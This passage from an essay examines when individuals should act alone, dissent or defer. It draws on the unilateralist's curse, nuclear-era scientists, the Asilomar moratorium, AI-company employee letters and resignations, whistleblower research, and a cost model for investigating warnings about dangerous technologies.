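Neither man stepped far outside his role. Petrov's job was to judge whether alarms were real, and a brigade's chief of staff would be expected to speak up if a captain was about to make a terrible mistake. Like Szilard, they were also trained insiders. Petrov was an engineer who knew the warning system well, and Arkhipov had survived a reactor accident on another submarine the year before. Their stories are a good argument for having knowledgeable people in a position to say no, but they don't show that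 someone without such knowledge should take over. The stories are also famous because both men turned out to be right. A commander who had dismissed a real attack or fired at a harmless ship would be remembered for a failure of discipline.

### Youyang Gu's COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a better example of an outsider's success. Youyang Gu was a data scientist with no experience of infectious diseases when he looked up "epidemiology" in March 2020 and read a Wikipedia page on how to model an epidemic. In an article for a16z, a venture capital firm, he recalls that about a month later the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included his machine-learning model among five that forecast deaths. He says it came to be considered one of the most accurate. He thinks it helped to have no preconceptions about how a virus behaves, though he also got advice online from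 many people, including experts.

Gu competed with specialists on a question he had barely studied before, and the government took him seriously. But officials could combine his forecasts with those of the epidemiologists instead of choosing between them. In a 2022 study, Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models of American COVID-19 deaths and found that an ensemble, which merged the forecasts of all the eligible models, was more accurate overall than any model that contributed to it. Gu stopped updating his forecasts in October 2020, a year before the study period ended, so the study did not directly test his model. An outsider can therefore be very useful without being the best judge available.

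New death counts also arrived every week, so within a few months anyone could see whether Gu's forecasts were good. Matt Clifford, an investor who contributed to the same article, observes that people who are right against the consensus often look much like cranks. The weekly counts could help to tell them apart during the pandemic, but there is no similar test for someone who claims to know better than the experts whether people could control a superhuman AI.

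### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most individuals judge well, letting each of them act alone can be dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the 20 most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Suppose that this would do more harm than good, and that each country has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general, if *N* people could each carry out a harmful act, and each has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody does it is:

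P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With 100 countries instead of 20, it would be above 99%.

In the model, *p* comes from errors in judgement. Each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value, V, plus a random error, so someone acts wrongly when V is negative but the error is large enough to make the total positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. With five such people, there is a 58% chance that the act happens. Nobody has to be selfish or biased, because the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

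Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other potential bidders thought the item was worth less.

In Condorcet's jury theorem, adding competent voters makes a group more reliable because the majority decides. When any one member can act alone, adding people makes the group less reliable, however competent they are. Shared errors make a majority less trustworthy, but they weaken the unilateralist's curse, because 20 people who always make the same mistake are no more likely to act wrongly than one person.

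Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Nuclear physics in early 1939 also fits the model. Joseph Rotblat realised independently that fission might produce a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody, as Szilard was asking his own colleagues to do. But several laboratories could make the necessary measurements, so the secret lasted only until one of them decided to publish.

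### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the *principle of conformity* and suggest three ways to follow it.

The simplest approach is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and sometimes they don't know who else could act. It also doesn't work if the evidence itself is dangerous, as it was for Szilard.

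Individuals can also adjust their judgement by considering what it would mean if nobody else favoured the act. Suppose an act is as likely to be good as harmful, and each country judges correctly 95% of the time. A country that judges the act to be good should put the odds that it is good at 19 to 1. If it learns that one equally reliable country disagrees, the odds return to even, and if a second disagrees, they become 19 to 1 against. People can partly allow for this even when they can't communicate. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the only person able to act should go ahead if her estimate of the act's value is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. Few people could make this calculation in practice, since they would have to know how many others could act and how large their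 errors tend to be.

Under the last remedy, people let a law, a vote or an agreed person decide, even if they still believe that the group is wrong. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because height has nothing to do with optimism. In a more practical example, American biologists agreed in 1974 to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They held off until a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines in February 1975.

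Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should vote, though. If only those who can carry out the act may vote, the result will favour action, because people who thought the act was a bad idea never developed the means to do it. This would also exclude the millions of others whom the act may affect. National laws help only within a country, since the most optimistic government can still allow what the others forbid.

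### Acting, blocking and declining

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree before something can happen. The most pessimistic person can then block it, so good ideas fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. The table shows how much the decision rule matters when 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging an act.

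| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 64% | Almost never |
| A majority must agree | Almost never | Almost never |
| Everyone must agree | Almost never | 64% |

Majority rule does so well in the model because the model assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are in practice. If a majority may share the same mistake, the choice of rule depends on which error would be worse. A society that wrongly blocks a useful technology can usually reverse the decision later, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. That is a good reason to require several people's consent before launching a nuclear weapon, though requiring it for everyday decisions in a hospital would work badly.

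An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous system doesn't block it if her employer can hire someone else. Because her refusal can't impose her judgement on everyone, the unilateralist's curse gives her no reason to go along with her colleagues, but refusing alone may also achieve very little. Arkhipov's objection could have mattered far more, especially if he had a veto, because nobody could have replaced him in time.

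### Would conformity silence warnings?

The strongest objection to the principle of conformity comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who defied their contemporaries have done far more good than harm. Besides Petrov, its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. According to the post, a 2013 draft of the paper on the curse acknowledged that the principle could seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Dissenters face ridicule, lost promotions and sometimes prison, so a new rule against acting alone might discourage people who are already too cautious.

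Bostrom and colleagues agree that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that the unilateralist's curse could have been useful in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so deference may be weaker than it was in Galileo's time. The successes are also a poor guide to acts that could harm everyone, because nobody on the post's list risked a catastrophe on that scale by being wrong.

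A commenter on the post suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." If people adopt the majority's opinions as well as obeying its decisions, their errors become more alike and the majority is less likely to be right. So anyone who wants groups to decide has a reason to protect people who disagree with the majority.

That protection should usually cover speaking out. A person who warns the authorities leaves them to decide what to do, so a mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken act. Mistaken warnings are likely, because if 20 people each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is again 64%. Officials can investigate a false alarm and dismiss it, as long as they don't treat every warning as proof. The exception is a warning that reveals how to do the dangerous thing. Szilard could warn Roosevelt in private, but Joliot's group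 published its neutron measurements, and nobody could undo that once German physicists had read them.

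## Dissent, refusal and protest

Szilard's private warning reached a president who was willing to act on it, but other people find that the institution in charge has heard their objection and intends to carry on anyway. The *rebellious response* is to oppose that institution by objecting, refusing work, resigning, disclosing its secrets or protesting in public. Rebels can seldom stop a technology themselves, so they have to change what other people do.

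Dissent by people in a field gives a government different information from protest by outsiders. A physicist who objects to a weapon may know something officials don't, so her objection is some evidence about the danger. Marchers usually can't add technical knowledge, but they can show how many citizens refuse to accept the risk.

### Two objections to the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and he asked to go home. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

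Rotblat asked only for permission to leave, and there is no sign that his departure affected the work. Intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He showed that it was worthless, but their chief still insisted that he tell nobody his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not learn from his example. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no such doubts about the work. He concluded from other conversations that some of those who did have doubts stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because it might save American lives, and some because they feared for their careers.

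Rotblat did not publish this story until 1985, and it may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that British officials pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists and wanted only British citizens in their delegation, but Rotblat was Polish. He may have left for both reasons. His influence came later, from organising. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, describes how he helped bring 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, to a Canadian village in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings continued, and in 1995 he and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

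Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected while they were still working there. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking international control. Otherwise, they argued, an arms race would begin at once, and other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start.

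The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years later. The Chicago scientists had disclaimed any special authority on politics, yet they forecast this better than they forecast progress in bomb design. They thought that in ten years 20 kilograms of material might produce an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. Los Alamos produced an explosion of roughly that size five weeks later, with about six kilograms of plutonium. Project secrecy probably kept the Chicago scientists from knowing how far the designers had got.

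James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was out of town, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists advising that committee then rejected a demonstration because they did not believe it would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Szilard followed with a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

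The Franck Report therefore made no visible difference to the decision, but it helped create a movement. Some of the same scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and others formed groups that pressed for international control of nuclear energy. The American government produced a plan for such control in 1946, but the United Nations could not agree on one.

### Fields that stopped their own work

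Biologists had more success in 1974, when they could halt the work by declining to do it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

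The call for a pause was hardly a rebellion, since the signatories included leaders of the field, the National Academy of Sciences had asked for their advice, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Some 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on ways to contain the experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their work.

The meeting was narrow in membership and agenda. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that nobody came from China or the Global South. A few lawyers attended and warned that if the scientists didn't take the lead, less sympathetic people would step in (Connecticut Public, 2025), so self-restraint was also a way for the scientists to keep control. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, observed that the organisers left the genetic modification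 of people and possible abuses of the research off the agenda.

Biological weapons were among the abuses that the Asilomar organisers excluded. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), they justified this by pointing to the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent three scientists to Asilomar, but it was planning secret weapons research with the same techniques. A voluntary moratorium that relied on scientists caring what their colleagues thought could do little to restrain a military programme.

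The feared accidents did not happen, and the institutes relaxed their rules within a few years. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. Even if the alarm was mostly false, it did fairly little harm, because it delayed the field by only months and the field then grew quickly.

The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria in 2024 stopped early. They thought nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade, and Nielsen says curiosity had driven much of the earlier work, so they lost little by stopping. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms.

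Researchers have found it harder to agree on where work towards a mirror cell should stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help companies produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. At meetings in 2025, some scientists wanted to stop before making the ribosome, while others thought this would mean giving up useful medicine to avoid a remote danger. The agreement not to build the cell is voluntary, which leaves it open to the unilateralist's curse, where a single group that underestimates the danger can go ahead even if every other group holds back.

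### Objections inside AI companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of such work. They said that no company or country could easily slow down while its competitors carried on.

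The letter was a mild form of dissent, since it did not ask for a pause and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees wanted to slow down immediately.

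OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Sam Altman also said it might be necessary to pace development. But Altman linked his remarks to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before. The companies' pauses later in the summer also followed security failures. The White House accord of September covered controls and audits inside each company, not the shared means of slowing down that the employees had requested.

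Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years training models. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the AI race. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* says he urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances in capability.

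More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His main claim was that people building AI privately feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He revealed no secret documents, but some colleagues confirmed the claim. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

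Hubinger stayed even though he thinks the danger is large, so Coxon's resignation is better evidence of what Coxon was willing to take part in than of how large the danger is. His colleagues' public agreement may be more informative, because they had reasons to keep quiet.

Coxon gained an audience. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he asked for a slowdown and said that "kill switches" would not be enough in the long run. It is harder to show that he changed company policy. Four days after his resignation, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, but the promise also followed a summer of security failures, and Coxon had asked for much more.

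### What happens to whistleblowers

People who disclose wrongdoing often suffer retaliation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the stock-market regulator did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. The sample leaves out any fraud that nobody discovered.

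Speaking up inside a company may also help it. In a 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from internal reporting systems and found that companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. Better-run companies may simply encourage more reports, so the finding doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits. But it is a reason not to treat many complaints as a sign of a bad company.

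One refusal at OpenAI had a clear effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back the shares and released former employees from the promise. This made it easier for others to speak, though it did not directly make any AI system safer.

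Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, if they report to the authorities or to suitable people in the company. It would probably not have protected Coxon, because he trained models and made his case on social media.

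The New York council has also considered rewarding whistleblowers with a share of any fines. Dyck and his colleagues found some support for such rewards. Employees brought 41% of fraud cases to light in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. But a fine requires a broken rule, and an auditor can check a false invoice far more easily than a prediction of human extinction. Rewards should help most when a company hides test results or violates its legal duties, and least when its conduct is lawful but reckless.

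### Protest by outsiders

Public protest has sometimes changed policy on dangerous technology. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear tests, whose fallout was contaminating children's milk. The demonstrations started a movement called Women Strike for Peace. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave it much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. He also credited other campaigners, including Linus Pauling.

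A protest can succeed and still lead to a bad decision. Decades of opposition helped persuade Germany to close its nuclear power stations. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from the fossil fuels burned instead. The estimate depends on how they value the risk of a nuclear accident and model the electricity market, but the protesters clearly did not have to compare the harms of nuclear power and fossil fuels correctly to influence the decision.

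Protest about AI has a shorter record. Common Dreams reports on a March Against AI Extinction in London in late 2026 and on calls for a global pause. In September, before the march, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Sanders had promised legislation the day after Coxon resigned, and quoted the warnings of people who build AI. Protesters and insiders may therefore depend on each other, since insiders make a fear credible and protesters give politicians a reason to act on it.

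### Whether dissent improves decisions

We can't know what would have happened in 1945 without the Franck Report, so historical cases are a poor test of how dissent affects a group's thinking. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied this in the laboratory. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, people looked at letter strings such as "tNOWap" and named the first word they saw, usually "now". Nemeth and Kwan told some of them that one other person had seen "won", the word spelled backwards, and told others that three people had.

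On later strings of letters, people who had heard about a lone dissenter looked for words forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more of them. People who had heard about a majority tended to copy the majority's method of reading backwards and neglected their own. Hearing a different view had made people search more widely, even though the dissenter had not given them the answers. Strong chess players had stopped searching this widely once they saw a familiar solution.

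Many organisations try to get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone as devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues compared such advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned advocate, even when the advocate believed the view she argued. In one experiment, an assigned advocate also led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

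The participants had little at stake, and Nemeth measured the quality of their thinking over a short session, not the results of real decisions. Still, her work suggests that an official critic at an AI company can't replace people who actually disagree. It also shows a drawback of resigning. Coxon's warning reached far more people after he left Anthropic, but the company lost someone who could have objected in its meetings.

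### When the warning is wrong

Dissenters can also be sincere, persistent and mistaken. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider until further studies proved it safe. They feared it would create black holes or strangelets. A judge dismissed the case that September because the American contribution to the project was too small to give the court jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 and said a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint about the collider that year, saying that general distrust of established physics was not enough.

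The American courts did not decide whether the collider was safe, and judges would have struggled to do so. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, had already responded to public worry by asking physicists to review the dangers again. Their review and the study by Giddings and Mangano took a few physicists some months and gave the public a stronger safety argument than before. Obeying the critics would have idled a machine that cost several billion dollars and might have prevented the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The alarm also frightened many people and led to death threats against some physicists.

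An invented example shows why officials should expect many alarms like this. Suppose that people develop 1,000 technologies, of which 10 would each cause a disaster. Dissenters warn about 9 of those 10 and about 198 of the 990 harmless ones. The share of warnings that are right is:

9 / (9 + 198) ≈ 4%

These dissenters are fairly good judges, because they warn about 90% of dangerous technologies and only 20% of harmless ones. Most of their warnings are wrong only because dangerous technologies are so rare. Just one of the 793 technologies without a warning is dangerous, and a technology that attracts a warning is more than 30 times as likely to be dangerous as one that doesn't.

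Suppose each technology is worth $10 billion, each disaster costs $100 billion and each investigation costs $50 million. Investigators recognise 8 of the 9 real dangers but wrongly condemn 10 of the 198 harmless technologies.

| Response to the 207 warnings | Disasters prevented | Technologies given up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Investigate, then stop what looks dangerous | 8 | 18 | Gain of about $610 billion |
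| Obey them all | 9 | 207 | Loss of about $1,170 billion |

Investigating warnings is worthwhile even though about 96% of them are false, because an investigation costs far less than a disaster. Obeying every warning prevents one more disaster than investigating does, but gives up another 189 technologies. That trade would be worthwhile only if each disaster cost more than about $1.9 trillion. A disaster that endangered everyone's life would easily exceed that, so the argument against obeying every warning is much weaker for existential risks than for ordinary ones.

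Punishing dissenters would make their warnings more reliable only if it discouraged mistaken dissenters more than correct ones. If fear silenced half of the dissenters at random, about 4% of the remaining warnings would still be right, but more than half of the dangers would go unmentioned.

The gain from investigating also depends on whether investigators can tell a real danger from a false one. If they guessed at random, they would condemn half the technologies in each group, and society would lose about $600 billion. With an unprecedented technology, they may at first do little better than that. A temporary halt could then be worth more than an immediate verdict. If it cost $500 million to delay each of the 207 technologies while researchers learned to investigate as well as those in the table, the delays would cost about $104 billion and society would still gain about $500 billion. The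 delay would be wasted if the researchers learned nothing.
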